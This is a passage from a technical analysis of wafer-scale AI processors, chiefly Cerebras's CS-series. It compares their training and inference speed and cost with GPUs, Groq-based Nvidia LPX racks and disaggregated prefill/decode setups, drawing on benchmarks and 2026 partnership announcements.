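| 20 billion | 7,613 hours | 1.9 PFLOPS | 25% |

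The CS-2 handled models of very different sizes without losing speed, as weight streaming is meant to allow. But it ran at only a quarter of its peak speed, compared with the 40% assumed for GPUs in the earlier cost estimates. Zhang and colleagues found that arithmetic, not memory bandwidth, limited nearly all their training runs. One exception was the largest model, which slowed at large batch sizes. Cerebras has had two years to improve its software since then, so the CS-3 and CS-4 may do better.

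In *DABench-LLM*, Hu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at how the CS-2 uses its cores. They trained small models similar to GPT-2 on machines at Argonne National Laboratory and the Pittsburgh Supercomputing Center. When the whole model was kept on the wafer, the largest that fit had 72 layers and about 500 million weights, and one with 78 layers failed. By Kundu and colleagues' rule of thumb, the weights, gradients and optimizer data for a model of that size take up only 4 to 8 GB, so activations and the cores' own programs must use much of the wafer's 40 GB. Hu and colleagues found that the programs' share of memory rose sharply beyond 36 layers, and speed fell.

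The CS-2 reached at most 338 trillion FLOPs per second in these tests. Hu and colleagues call this about 20% efficiency, which implies a peak of only 1.7 PFLOPS. Using the 7.5 PFLOPS peak given by Zhang and colleagues, the efficiency is 4.5%. Hu and colleagues caution that they estimated their figure partly from data the compiler produced before the run. Small models are also hard to spread over 850,000 cores. The compiler assigned up to 93% of the cores to the model, but almost as many of these moved data as did arithmetic.

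Switching to weight streaming cut the speed of one small model from 660,000 to 530,000 tokens per second, a loss of about 20%. That is a modest slowdown given that weight streaming makes it possible to train models that don't fit on the wafer. Running two copies of the model side by side on one wafer raised the speed to 980,000 tokens per second, so a single copy had left much of the wafer idle.

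Hu and colleagues also tested AI chips from SambaNova and Graphcore. Memory bandwidth limited both of those chips but not the wafer. By the paper's figures, the wafer still ran at about 20% of its peak arithmetic speed, compared with 18% for SambaNova's chip and 41% for Graphcore's. The researchers decline to rank the machines because they consider a fair comparison too difficult, and they do not report prices.

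### A wafer with its own DRAM

Weight streaming may not be the best way to train on a wafer. Wang and colleagues simulated a different design, in which 56 separately made processor chips sit on a wafer-sized base that connects them. Each chip has 70 GB of DRAM beside it, for a total of 3,920 GB, so a large model can stay on the wafer during training.

The WATOS software searches for a good way to divide the model among the chips. It also lets chips with spare memory store activations for chips that have run out, and recalculates some activations instead of storing them. On the simulated wafer, WATOS trained models an average of 1.53 times as fast as weight streaming. The gain was largest with small batches and short sequences, when each delivery of weights serves fewer tokens.

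WATOS was also 1.92 times as fast as eight simulated Blackwell Ultra GPUs running Megatron, a widely used training program. Each simulated GPU has a peak speed of 5 PFLOPS, more than twice the B200's dense 16-bit peak, so that the eight together match the wafer. Matching it with real B200s would take about 18. The simulation also uses a DRAM bandwidth of 2 terabytes per second for both the GPUs and the wafer. If that figure is per GPU, it is a quarter of a B200's bandwidth and may have slowed the GPUs.

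Wang and colleagues do not estimate what their wafer would cost. It would need a wafer-sized base, 56 large chips and as much DRAM as 14 Blackwell Ultra GPUs, so it might well be expensive. Their results suggest that the DRAM Cerebras plans to stack on its CS-6 could speed up training as well as serving, if the DRAM has enough bandwidth.

### Which models have been trained on wafers

Cerebras's first well-known language models were the Cerebras-GPT family, which *Distributed LLMs and Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) lists at 111 million to 13 billion weights. Cerebras trained them on the Pile, following the "Chinchilla" rule of about 20 training tokens per weight.

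Jais 2 is much larger, with versions of 8 billion and 70 billion weights that its developers trained from scratch on up to 64 CS-2s. The training text included 624 billion Arabic tokens, or 28% of the mix, which implies a total of about 2.2 trillion tokens. At the speed Zhang and colleagues measured, 64 CS-2s would take about three months to train the 70-billion-weight version. Around 130 B200s at 40% utilization could train it in the same time. The developers also used the cluster for many smaller experiments, including 56 tests of different mixtures of training text.

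The table compares these models with two from leading American companies. The GPT-4 figure is a public estimate that Patel and Singh cite.

| Model | Weights | Training FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Cerebras-GPT, largest version | 13 billion | about 2 × 10²² |
| Jais 2, largest version | 70 billion | about 9 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3 70B | 70 billion | about 6 × 10²⁴ |
| GPT-4 | undisclosed | about 10²⁵ |

Training Jais 2 took about a seventh as much computation as training Llama 3 70B, and less than a tenth of the estimated amount for GPT-4, a 2023 model. Jais 2 shows that wafers can train a useful model of moderate size from start to finish. It is weaker evidence about cost, because Cerebras helped develop the model and the university was Cerebras's largest customer in 2025. An organization that already owns the machines has good reason to use them even if GPUs would be cheaper.

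As of late 2026, no leading AI company appears to have trained a flagship model on wafers. OpenAI's 750-megawatt agreement is for inference, and the company uses Cerebras machines to serve GPT-5.6 Sol. Companies don't always disclose what they train on, so smaller or experimental runs may have gone unreported. But a successful frontier training run would be valuable publicity for Cerebras, and Cerebras has not announced one.

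### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning may suit wafers better than the rest of training, because much of the work is decode. In GRPO, a common method, a model writes several answers to the same question, a program or another model scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. On difficult problems, the model may write tens of thousands of tokens before it receives a score.

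If each update has to wait for the longest answer, training time depends on generation speed per user. If the longest answer is always 100,000 tokens, the waits over 1,000 updates total 29 days at 40 tokens per second and just over one day at 1,000 tokens per second. Faster generation would not shorten the time spent running tests or updating the weights.

The wafers would need new weights after every update, but this should not be a serious obstacle. For DeepSeek V4 Pro on 40 wafers, each wafer would load about 20 GB, which would take 0.13 seconds at the full speed of its links.

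The case for wafers is weaker on cost. A developer can generate thousands of answers at once, so GPUs can run the large batches that make their tokens cheapest. Developers can also avoid much of the waiting by training on finished answers while the longest ones are still being generated, although some answers then come from a slightly outdated version of the model. Wafers are therefore most likely to be worth their price when a company urgently needs results or when long answers hold up a large, expensive training cluster.

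The clearest practical evidence so far points the other way. Jais 2's developers used wafers for pretraining and most of the later training, but ran the last stage of GRPO on Nvidia A100 and H100 GPUs. They don't explain why. Slow generation is probably not the reason, since the finished model's chat service runs on Cerebras hardware at up to 2,000 tokens per second. Cerebras's software may not yet have supported alternating between generating answers and training on them.

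## Sharing the work between wafers and GPUs

Wafers generate text quickly, but GPUs with the same total power rating process prompts much faster, as the MeshRT tests showed. An operator can therefore use GPUs or similar chips for prefill and wafers for decode, an arrangement called disaggregated inference. Amazon, AMD and Nvidia all agreed in 2026 to build such systems with Cerebras.

### One request on two machines

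Operators of GPUs already separate the two phases, so that one user's long prompt does not hold up another user's answer. Hadidi (2026), in *Should You Split Decode?*, calls this standard industry practice. With wafers, a request goes through these steps:

1. A scheduler sends the prompt to a group of GPUs that hold a complete copy of the model.
2. The GPUs process the whole prompt in parallel and compute the KV cache, layer by layer.
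3. The GPUs send the cache over the network, and each wafer receives the part for its own layers.
4. The wafers, which hold a second copy of the weights, store the cache in SRAM and generate the answer token by token.

In Nvidia's version, its Dynamo software schedules the work and Cerebras's KVPortal moves the cache, as Peddie reports in *Cerebras and Nvidia split the inference job* (2026).

The extra copy of the weights takes up little of the GPUs' memory. Kimi K2.6's trillion weights need about 500 GB at 4 bits each, which fits on two Blackwell Ultra GPUs. The wafers need as much memory as before, so the minimum number of wafers stays the same.

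### How long the transfer takes

The slowest link between the machines sets the transfer time:

transfer time = size of the KV cache ÷ bandwidth of the slowest link

With Llama 3 70B, a prompt of about 30,000 tokens produces a 10 GB cache. A CS-3 can receive it in 67 milliseconds at 150 GB per second, and a CS-4 in 33 milliseconds. If the model is spread over several wafers, each receives only its share, so the transfer can be faster. An ordinary 100-gigabit network link carries only 12.5 GB per second and would take 0.8 seconds.

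The transfer delays the first token but does not slow down the rest of the answer. A single B200 would need at least 1.9 seconds to process the same prompt, so the 67-millisecond transfer adds less than 4% to the wait. The GPUs can avoid most of this delay by sending each layer's cache while they compute the next layers.

The delay matters more for short answers. At 1,000 tokens per second, a 1,000-token answer takes one second to generate, and the transfer adds 7%. A coding agent's 100-token instruction to run a test takes 0.1 seconds, and the transfer adds 67%.

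Short answers can also overload the links. Refilling all 44 GB of a CS-3's memory takes 0.29 seconds, about as long as generating 300 tokens at 1,000 tokens per second. If most answers are much shorter than 300 tokens, caches may arrive too slowly to keep the wafer busy. Reusing old caches reduces the traffic, but the GPUs also need the earlier part of a conversation to process new tokens, so either both sides must keep a copy or they must send it back and forth.

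In *Prefill/Decode-Aware Evaluation of LLM Inference on Emerging AI Accelerators*, Usami, Vishwanath and Bethel (2026) estimated how much time a similar pairing would save. They ran Llama 2 7B separately on one Nvidia A100 and on a GroqRack, a machine that spreads the model over the SRAM of 72 Groq cards. From those measurements, they calculated how the two machines would perform if connected. The table applies their measurements to a prompt and an answer of 1,600 tokens each, with a 25-gigabit link for the pair.

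| | Reading the prompt | Sending the cache | Writing the answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 alone | 0.1 s | – | 21.8 s | 21.9 s |
| GroqRack alone | 4.1 s | – | 4.9 s | 9.0 s |
| A100 with GroqRack | 0.1 s | 0.3 s | 4.9 s | 5.3 s |

The GroqRack's software read the prompt one token at a time, which exaggerates the benefit of giving that work to a GPU. The comparison with the A100 alone does not have this problem. There, the pair is faster whenever

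prompt length × transfer time per token < answer length × time saved per token

On the 25-gigabit link, the A100 alone wins only if the prompt is at least 42 to 52 times as long as the answer. At 100 gigabits, the prompt must be at least 169 to 203 times as long.

The same rule favors wafers even more strongly. If a GPU generates 50 tokens per second with Llama 3 70B and wafers generate 1,000, the wafers save 19 milliseconds per token. Sending one prompt token's cache at a CS-3's full bandwidth takes about 2.2 microseconds, so the transfer would cancel out the time saved only if the prompt were more than 8,000 times as long as the answer.

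Usami and colleagues left out prices, so these results show how long one user waits but not what serving costs. The A100 also produced more tokens in total than the GroqRack once it served more than four requests at a time.

### The three partnerships

Only the AMD arrangement was clearly running in Cerebras's own cloud by early December 2026.

| Partner | Hardware for prefill | Announced | Status in early December 2026 |
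|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Trainium | March 2026 | Not yet in service |
| AMD | AMD GPUs | July 2026 | In production |
| Nvidia | GB300 NVL72 racks | December 2026 | First customer deployments under way |

Amazon (2026) announced that its Trainium chips would handle prefill and CS-3s would handle decode, connected by Amazon's data center network. It planned to offer the service through Bedrock, its platform for renting AI models, within "the next couple of months". Amazon and Cerebras had signed a definitive agreement by June, according to MarketBeat's *Cerebras Systems Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). On Cerebras's August 2026 earnings call, its chief executive, Andrew Feldman, said the service was expected in the first quarter of 2027.

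Amazon has since introduced its own chip for the same job. Dotson reports in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (2026) that the new system uses Trainium3 for prefill and an SRAM-based chip for decode. Amazon's Ergo model generates 400 tokens per second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 on the pair. Ergo has 1.1 trillion weights, 55 billion of which are active for each token (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*, 2026). Trainium3SR became available in a limited preview on December 1, before the Cerebras service had opened.

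AMD (2026) said in July that Cerebras would install AMD's Helios racks in its own data centers and offer the combined service in the second half of the year. Talpade (2026) reported on November 17, in *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference*, that the system was in production.

Nvidia's agreement followed on December 1. The companies planned to add the service to Cerebras's cloud before the end of the year, and to bring in Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin racks and the CS-4 and CS-5 in 2027.

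### What "five times" means

Cerebras says that adding GPUs gives five times the throughput of a system that uses wafers for both phases, at the same speed per user. AMD's July announcement was based on a model of tokens per second per kilowatt for Kimi K2.6, and Talpade now gives the same factor for the system in production. On the August call, Feldman instead described the gain as up to five times as many tokens from each Cerebras system, a measure that leaves out the GPUs' power and cost.

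A wafer that spends 80% of its time processing prompts (prefill) could generate five times as many tokens if GPUs took over that work and it did only decode. If the GPUs add a quarter to the total power, prefill would have to take up about 84% of the wafer's time to give the same gain per unit of power.

The gain therefore depends on the workload. Suppose a wafer needs a tenth as long to read a prompt token as to generate an answer token. Prefill would then take 80% of its time only with 40 new prompt tokens per answer token. Summarizing a long document briefly could easily reach that ratio, while answering a short question at length would fall far below it. AMD did not publish the prompt and answer lengths behind its figure.

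The claim compares the pair with wafers alone, so it does not show that the pair is cheaper than GPUs alone. It also does not reduce the earlier estimate of $1.24 per million output tokens for DeepSeek V4 Pro to a fifth, because that estimate already assumed that the wafers did no prefill. The full cost also includes the GPUs that do the prefill, which SemiAnalysis estimated at $0.23 per million input tokens for DeepSeek R1 on H200s. At that rate, eight input tokens per output token would add $1.84, for a total of about $3.08 per million output tokens. Newer GPUs or reused caches would reduce the added cost.

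### A test with cheaper prefill chips

A working system without wafers gives some evidence that mixing hardware can save money. In *HBM Is Not All You Need*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) connected four Tenstorrent chips for prefill to one Nvidia A100 for decode. The Tenstorrent chips cost about $1,300 each and use GDDR memory, which is cheaper and slower than HBM. Prefill needs little memory bandwidth, and an A100 processing a 4,000-token prompt left about 97% of its bandwidth unused.

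The A100 and the Tenstorrent chips store numbers in different formats, so the A100 cannot read the Tenstorrent chips' KV cache directly. Converting the cache to the A100's 16-bit format before sending it would double the network traffic. The researchers instead sent the 8-bit cache unchanged and had the A100 convert it during use. Scores on three mathematics benchmarks stayed within 1.4 percentage points of those for a system that used 16-bit numbers throughout.

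The test compared the mixed system with two A100s, one for each phase. It measured the highest request rate at which at least 90% of requests met limits on both the wait for the first token and the time per later token. The cost comparison counts each Tenstorrent chip as one-twelfth of an A100.

| Model | Prompt and answer length | Served requests per dollar, relative to two A100s |
|---|---|---|
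| Qwen3-4B | 512 and 512 tokens | 0.8 times |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,024 and 384 | 3.5 times |
| Qwen3-14B | 2,048 and 256 | 4.8 times |
| Qwen3-32B | 4,096 and 64 | 3.0 times |

The mixed system performed worse on the smallest model because one A100 could process the short prompts very quickly. With larger models and longer prompts, prefill overloaded the A100, and four cheap chips handled more requests than it could.

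The savings come from replacing an expensive prefill chip with cheap ones, whereas Cerebras's partners use high-end hardware for prefill. The latency limits were also loose, allowing 60 to 240 milliseconds per token, or about 4 to 17 tokens per second. The test therefore supports using different chips for the two phases, but does not show whether adding wafers saves money at 1,000 tokens per second.

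### Splitting each layer

Operators can also divide decode itself. Each layer of a model has an attention part, which reads the KV cache, and a feed-forward part, which in a mixture-of-experts model contains the experts. In attention/feed-forward disaggregation, machines with HBM hold the caches and compute attention, while SRAM machines hold the feed-forward weights and compute the rest. Nvidia plans to pair its Rubin GPUs with Groq chips this way, and Xie and colleagues report that Cerebras claims to support it too.

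This would address the wafer's memory shortage more directly than moving prefill would. With the caches in HBM, DeepSeek V4 Pro would need about 19 wafers instead of 40 for 256 long requests, and extra users or longer conversations would require more HBM but not more wafers.

The drawback is that each token must cross the network twice in every mixture-of-experts layer. DeepSeek-V3 has 58 such layers, so Hadidi counts 116 crossings per token. A CS-4 needs 3 microseconds to send data through its network switches, so the crossings would take 348 microseconds. This would limit each user to about 2,900 tokens per second even if the calculations took no time.

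Processing several groups of requests in turn keeps the machines busy during these crossings. Hadidi's formula for the time per token is

time per token = layers × max(groups × slowest stage, sum of all stages)

The four stages are computing attention, sending the result, running the feed-forward calculation and sending that result back. The times in the next table are based on assumptions of 5 microseconds for attention, 2 for the feed-forward calculation and 3 for each transfer, over 58 layers.

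| Groups in progress | Time per layer | Speed per user | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 microseconds | 1,330 tokens/s | 1 times |
| 2 | 13 microseconds | 1,330 tokens/s | 2 times |
| 3 | 15 microseconds | 1,150 tokens/s | 2.6 times |
| 4 | 20 microseconds | 860 tokens/s | 2.6 times |

A second group doubles the output without slowing service for users. But extra groups cannot raise the speed per user, because every token still has to make the full round trip. Without the crossings, each layer would take 7 microseconds and each user would get about 2,460 tokens per second. Wafers are meant for fast service, so this loss of speed matters more for them than for GPUs running at ordinary speeds.

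Hadidi, who has worked at the chip companies d-Matrix and Volantis, used a computer model to test whether this second split is worthwhile. He compared systems that only separate prefill from decode with systems that also split decode, and searched for the best version of each within a 128-kilowatt power limit. The main comparisons covered four possible future AI models with 32,000-token prompts. For each system, he measured how many requests per second it could serve per kilowatt while producing the first token within 5 seconds and each later one within 50 milliseconds.

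Splitting decode gave no reliable advantage. Its largest lead was 8.1%, less than the 9% error Hadidi allows for in his model. That lead came from fitting eleven prefill units into the power budget instead of ten. When he optimized decode alone, the simpler, unsplit design produced more tokens per kilowatt in every case.

Published measurements can look more favorable. The FastAFD system produced 1.35 to 1.45 times as many tokens per GPU as a conventional setup. Hadidi's model gives similar gains for the same configurations, but predicts a 6% loss when each design uses its GPUs as well as it can.

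These findings have limited relevance to wafers. Hadidi based his SRAM machine on Nvidia's Groq system, and the feed-forward weights of the four models did not fit on such machines within the power budget. Wafers would have the same problem. The smallest model has 737 billion weights at one byte each, enough to fill 17 wafers, and 17 CS-3s use about 420 kilowatts. The main speed limit was also only 20 tokens per second per user. Hadidi's model also substantially overestimates the throughput of individual systems, although its comparisons between designs are more accurate.

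### A ratio fixed at purchase

Xie and colleagues object that an operator fixes the ratio of prefill to decode hardware when it orders the machines, but the workload changes over the five or more years they are in use. Reasoning models increased decode work by writing longer answers. Coding agents then reduced prefill work because most of each prompt is already cached. A company with only GPUs can move them between the two phases.

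Consider an operator that spends $40 million on wafers and $10 million on GPUs, in proportions that keep both fully busy.

| Change in the work | GPUs in use | Wafers in use | Value of idle hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | $0 |
| Half as many new prompt tokens | 50% | 100% | $5 million |
| Answers twice as long | 50% | 100% | $5 million |
| Twice as many new prompt tokens | 100% | 50% | $20 million |

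Having too few GPUs is a more expensive mistake than having too many, because it leaves wafers idle for lack of prompts. An operator would therefore benefit from having spare GPUs, especially if it can use them for other work.

Cerebras's Feldman replied to the objection on the August call, saying that companies with large GPU fleets could pair some of those GPUs with wafers instead of buying new ones for prefill. NVIDIA says the joint design lets operators move GPUs between prefill and other work as demand changes. An operator can assign more GPUs to prefill when prompts get longer and return them to its ordinary service when prompts get shorter.

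The GPUs need a fast connection to the wafers, so a company cannot use spare GPUs in a distant data center. The reply also applies only to the GPUs. If demand for fast answers falls, there is little other work the wafers can do economically. GPUs can take the extra requests if demand rises, but those users get GPU speeds. Feldman himself said that disaggregation particularly suits work with known traffic patterns.

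Hadidi's simulations suggest how much this flexibility is worth. He kept a system's hardware and configuration fixed, then changed the model, prompt length, hardware specifications or measure of success. Its median loss was 36% compared with the best system for the new conditions. Changing how the same hardware divided the work cut the loss to 9%, and a reserve of 25% more machines or power cut it to 5%. The simulations did not include a wafer, which is harder to reassign than most of the hardware he modeled.

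## How fast GPUs and other chips can be made to generate tokens

A GPU server generates text for one user far more slowly than its memory bandwidth would allow. Z.ai's open model GLM-5 has 744 billion weights. With 8-bit weights, generating each token requires reading about 42 GB of them. Eight B200s have a combined bandwidth of 64 terabytes per second, so they could read 42 GB in 0.66 milliseconds and generate about 1,500 tokens per second. As of August 2026, the best result Shan and colleagues had recorded for the model at 8 bits with ordinary software was 136 tokens per second, or 7.3 milliseconds per token.

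### Where a GPU loses the time

A GPU runs a model as thousands of small programs called kernels. One kernel might multiply a matrix, the next normalize the result, and another exchange data with other GPUs. Each kernel has to start up, wait for earlier ones to finish, and write its results to HBM, where the next kernel reads them back. These delays are unimportant with a large batch, because each kernel has enough work to do, but with one user they can take longer than the work itself. For example, if 2,000 kernels each lost 3 microseconds, every token would take 6 milliseconds longer, which is most of the gap.

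Nvidia's CUDA graphs help a little by recording a sequence of kernels so that the server can launch them all with one command. But the kernels remain separate, and the GPU still clears its on-chip memory between them.

Newer GPUs alone don't solve the problem. Shan and colleagues note that memory bandwidth grows two- to threefold with each generation, but memory latency, the wait before the first byte arrives, has not improved.

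### TileRT

TileRT is software that compiles the whole decode phase into a single kernel. The server launches this kernel once, and it stays on the GPU while the model generates text. Some groups of threads fetch the next weights from HBM while others do arithmetic or exchange results with other GPUs. Most intermediate results stay in on-chip memory.

TileRT also gives whole GPUs different jobs. In the attention layers of GLM-5.1, an updated version of GLM-5, one GPU selects the earlier tokens that matter most and the other seven compute attention. In a conventional setup, all eight would repeat the selection and then wait for one another.

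The table gives speeds per user from the InferenceX benchmark. TileRT ran on eight B200s with 8-bit weights.

| Prompt and answer length | TileRT, 8-bit | Best conventional result, 8-bit | Best conventional result, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 1,000 tokens | 494 tokens/s | 136 tokens/s | 256 tokens/s |
| 8,000 and 1,000 tokens | 340 tokens/s | 114 tokens/s | 181 tokens/s |

With 8-bit weights, TileRT was nearly twice as fast as the best 4-bit results, although 4-bit weights halve the amount of data to read. The 181 tokens per second came from a GB300 rack, whose fast links between 72 GPUs help little with a single request. TileRT did not yet support 4-bit weights, which would double its bandwidth limit to about 3,000 tokens per second. At 8 bits, it reached only a third of its bandwidth limit with short prompts and less than a quarter with longer ones.

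TileRT's main drawback is that each server handles only one request at a time. At the purchase price used earlier, $1.31 per GPU-hour, eight GPUs cost $10.48 an hour. If the server is never idle, a million output tokens cost about $5.90 at 494 tokens per second and $8.60 at 340, excluding the GPUs that do the prefill. The wafer estimate for DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has more than twice as many weights, was $1.24 to $2.48.

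An operator can add TileRT capacity one user at a time, and each user needs a server of eight GPUs that costs about $370,000. Storing GLM-5's 8-bit weights on wafers would take 17 CS-3s, which cost roughly $17 million, or as much as 46 GPU servers. Wafers running at TileRT's speed would therefore be cheaper only if more than 46 users wanted fast answers at the same time. With 4-bit weights on the wafers, the threshold falls to about 24 users.

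With the longer prompts, TileRT served a single user with only a third less throughput per GPU than a GB300 rack serving 12 requests at once. Counting input and output, TileRT processed 160 tokens per second per GPU, compared with the rack's 240. It gave its user 340 tokens per second, 2.2 times the 154 that each user of the rack received. Shan and colleagues estimate that, at the same cost per output token, TileRT can be up to twice as fast as conventional software.

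The public version of TileRT supports only GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 so far, and by August InferenceX had dropped GLM-5.1 from its main tests as out of date. TileRT's developers have to plan in advance how the GPU divides each calculation, where it stores each result and when it communicates. If a new model uses a different kind of attention, much of that plan no longer works. AI coding agents can speed up the tuning, but new designs still need expert engineers. Makers of specialized chips have the same problem with their compilers.

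### A fast tier or a separate machine

Xiaomi and Z.ai already use TileRT to sell fast versions of their models. Both set aside some of their existing GPUs for fast decode rather than buying new hardware. They kept conventional software for prefill and ordinary requests, so the same prefill GPUs can supply both the fast and ordinary services.

Shan and colleagues argue that this is what most buyers need, because the GPUs can return to ordinary service when demand for speed falls. A wafer-scale processor has to be much faster or much cheaper to justify a separate purchase.

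Software can bring a GPU closer to the limit set by its HBM bandwidth but cannot raise it. That limit matters most for dense models, which use every weight for every token. Eight B200s can read Llama 3 70B's 140 GB of 16-bit weights at most 457 times a second. Cerebras was already advertising 2,100 tokens per second for a 70-billion-weight Llama model in 2024, although it may have used speculative decoding to reach that speed.

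HBM bandwidth limits speed less for mixture-of-experts models, which read only some of their weights for each token, and it increases with each GPU generation. Nvidia's Rubin GPU has a memory bandwidth of 22 terabytes per second, so eight could read GLM-5's active weights about 4,200 times a second. For models like this, delays between operations limit speed more than bandwidth does, and better software may still make token generation much faster.

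### Nvidia's Groq chips

Nvidia also moved into SRAM-based hardware through a deal with Groq in December 2025 worth about $20 billion. Sacra's *Groq Acquisition Clears Path For Cerebras* describes the deal as a non-exclusive technology license and a transfer of key staff rather than a standard merger. Groq still runs its own cloud service and plans to install the chips that Nvidia now sells.

The first product of Nvidia's deal with Groq is the Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 small chips that Samsung makes on a 4 nm process. According to 3DTested's *Nvidia's $20 billion Groq deal produces its first chip*, the LPX displaced one of Nvidia's own planned chips. Nvidia announced in August 2026 that the LPX was in full production, with Nebius as its first cloud customer.

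An LPX rack has almost as much SRAM as a CS-4 rack. The LPX figures below come from NVIDIA.

| | Groq 3 LPX rack | Cerebras CS-4 rack |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 256 chips | 3 wafers |
| SRAM per processor | 0.5 GB | 44 GB |
| SRAM per rack | 128 GB | 132 GB |
| Memory bandwidth per rack | 40 PB/s | 130 PB/s |
| Peak arithmetic per rack | 315 PFLOPS (8-bit) | 93 PFLOPS (16-bit) |
| Link bandwidth per processor | 2,500 GB/s | 300 GB/s |

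The CS-4 has over three times the memory bandwidth, but each Groq chip has much faster links. Nvidia's figure of 2,500 GB per second for each chip's links includes both directions. Even half of that would be four times what a whole wafer can send, and a Groq chip has only about a ninetieth of the wafer's memory.

The Groq chips also spend less time setting up each transfer. In an ordinary network, two chips have to choose a link, synchronize and wait if the link is busy. For the tiny messages that decode requires, this setup can take longer than sending the data. Groq's compiler schedules every calculation and transfer to the exact clock cycle before the model runs, so a chip can send a result as soon as it is ready without first contacting the receiver. The chip can start sending after computing only 320 bytes, while the rest of the matrix multiplication continues. Each chip can also pass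 along data for other chips.

These links let many Nvidia chips share each layer of a model, so they all work on the same user's token, while in Cerebras's pipeline only one wafer at a time does. Small chips have more edge for their area than a wafer, which leaves more room for links. Nvidia can also mount the chips in the standard racks it uses for its other products, without Cerebras's custom power and cooling.

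Nvidia needs 256 separate chips, connected by thousands of links, to match the memory of three wafers. Sending data between chip packages takes more energy than moving it within a wafer.

### How fast the Groq chips are

In August 2026 Artificial Analysis tested an LPX system on Gemma 4 31B, a dense open model with 31 billion weights. Nvidia reports that the system generated a median of 3,431 tokens per second with a 100,000-token context and 3,382 with a 10,000-token context. In Nvidia's own test on a set of coding questions, the median was 4,767 tokens per second.

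Nvidia credits the chips' precise scheduling for keeping the speed steady as the context grew, but the choice of model also helped. Only 10 of Gemma 4's 60 layers attend to the whole context, and the other 50 attend to just the last 1,024 tokens. A model with full attention in every layer would probably slow down more.

As with the wafer, memory bandwidth does not limit the LPX's speed. Gemma's weights take up 62 GB at 16 bits. The rack could read them in about 1.6 microseconds, but each token took 291 microseconds, so it must spend nearly all of that time on something else.

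Nvidia says the LPX was four times as fast as the nearest public competitor, which was probably the Cerebras CS-3, according to ServeTheHome's *NVIDIA's Groq 3 LPU Accelerators for Heterogeneous AI Compute* (2026). StorageReview's *NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX Enters Full Production* points out that the comparison was uneven because Artificial Analysis measured the LPX on a private system before its release, while the competitors' results came from public services with other customers. The faster CS-4 should also close part of the gap. The test still shows that a system without wafer-scale chips can exceed 3,000 tokens per second.

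There is less evidence on cost. ServeTheHome reports that one LPX rack can decode 11,000 tokens per second on Gemma 4. If that is the total for all users, a rack can serve only about three people at full speed. Nvidia has not published a price, but if an LPX rack cost $3.3 million, like a GB200 rack, the hardware would cost about $2.40 per million tokens over four years. That is close to the higher wafer estimate, which is for a much larger model.

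3DTested reports that Nvidia is aiming for a high price of $45 per million tokens from trillion-weight models run on the LPX, which would leave plenty of room to pay for expensive hardware.

### Groq chips alongside Rubin GPUs

One LPX rack is too small for the largest models. A model with 2 trillion weights would fill about eight racks at 4 bits per weight, and 16 at 8 bits. More Than Moore's *NVIDIA Introduces Groq LP30 and LPX Nodes* questions whether the design suits models with a trillion weights or more. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, suggested that Groq chips could make up to a quarter of an installation.

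Nvidia therefore sells the LPX as a partner for Rubin GPUs, which can handle either prefill alone or both prefill and attention. Another option, which needs much less SRAM, is to run only the draft model for speculative decoding on the Groq chips and the full model on the GPUs.

NVIDIA claims that Rubin and LPX together produce up to 35 times as many tokens per megawatt as a GB200 rack when serving a 2-trillion-weight model at 400 tokens per second per user. A GB200 rack can serve very few users at that speed, if any, so even a modest increase in top speed makes the ratio very large. At lower speeds the advantage disappears. ServeTheHome reports that LPX's Groq chips raise the highest speed per user up to fivefold, but that total efficiency falls as they take on more of the work.

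Tschand, Oswald and colleagues, most of whom work at Nvidia, looked for a better way to divide the work in *Rethinking Heterogeneous System Disaggregation for Subquadratic Attention* (2026). They note that decode suits a GPU poorly. A Rubin needs 758 FLOPs per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy on 8-bit numbers, while a Groq chip needs only 8.2.

If the GPUs compute all the attention, every token has to cross between the GPUs and the Groq chips twice per layer. Tschand and colleagues noticed that many layers in recent models read only a fixed amount of data, however long the conversation is. Their method moves these layers to the Groq chips, along with the feed-forward weights. The GPUs keep only the layers that search the whole context, which are one in six in Gemma 4, and tokens cross much less often.

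The estimates of this effect come from a simulation of Rubin and LPX racks, using three AI models and a fixed power budget. The table compares the highest speed per user with that of Rubin GPUs without speculative decoding.

| System | Highest speed per user |
|---|---|
| Rubin alone, with speculative decoding | 1.5 to 1.6 times |
| Rubin computes all attention, LPX the rest | 1.7 to 2.4 times |
| Rubin does only the full-context work, LPX the rest | 2.7 to 3.4 times |

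When speed per user didn't matter, GPUs alone had 1.1 to 2.1 times the total throughput of the new arrangement. Tschand and colleagues also found that low latency on the link between the racks mattered much more than high bandwidth. These results are simulated, but the simulator was within 15% of measurements on B200s.

The same division of work might help a wafer paired with GPUs. Cerebras's low off-wafer bandwidth would matter less because each transfer between the wafer and the GPUs carries little data, but each transfer would still add delay.

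### Rubin on its own

Rubin GPUs also compete with wafers when used without Groq chips. They first appeared in MLPerf, an industry benchmark suite, in September 2026. The next table gives total output on DeepSeek R1, as listed in NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub*. The Rubin results are preview submissions, and the first two GB300 figures are a quarter of the output of a 288-GPU system.

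| Minimum speed per user | 72 GB300s | 72 Rubins | Rubin's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 676,000 tokens/s | 1,183,000 tokens/s | 1.7 times |
| 12.5 tokens/s | 507,000 tokens/s | 1,176,000 tokens/s | 2.3 times |
| 67 tokens/s | 260,000 tokens/s | 653,000 tokens/s | 2.5 times |

NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* advertises a gain of up to 3.7 times, which matches the result for a model that processes images and text under a tight time limit. It also credits new software with gains of up to 1.6 times since the previous round, in April.

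GPUs already generate tokens cheaply at these speeds. A rack of the older GB200s serving DeepSeek R1 produced 240,000 tokens per second at the 67-token minimum. At $1.31 per GPU-hour, that is about 11 cents per million output tokens. The estimated cost of serving V4 Pro on wafers is at least 11 times as high, though V4 Pro is harder to serve than R1.

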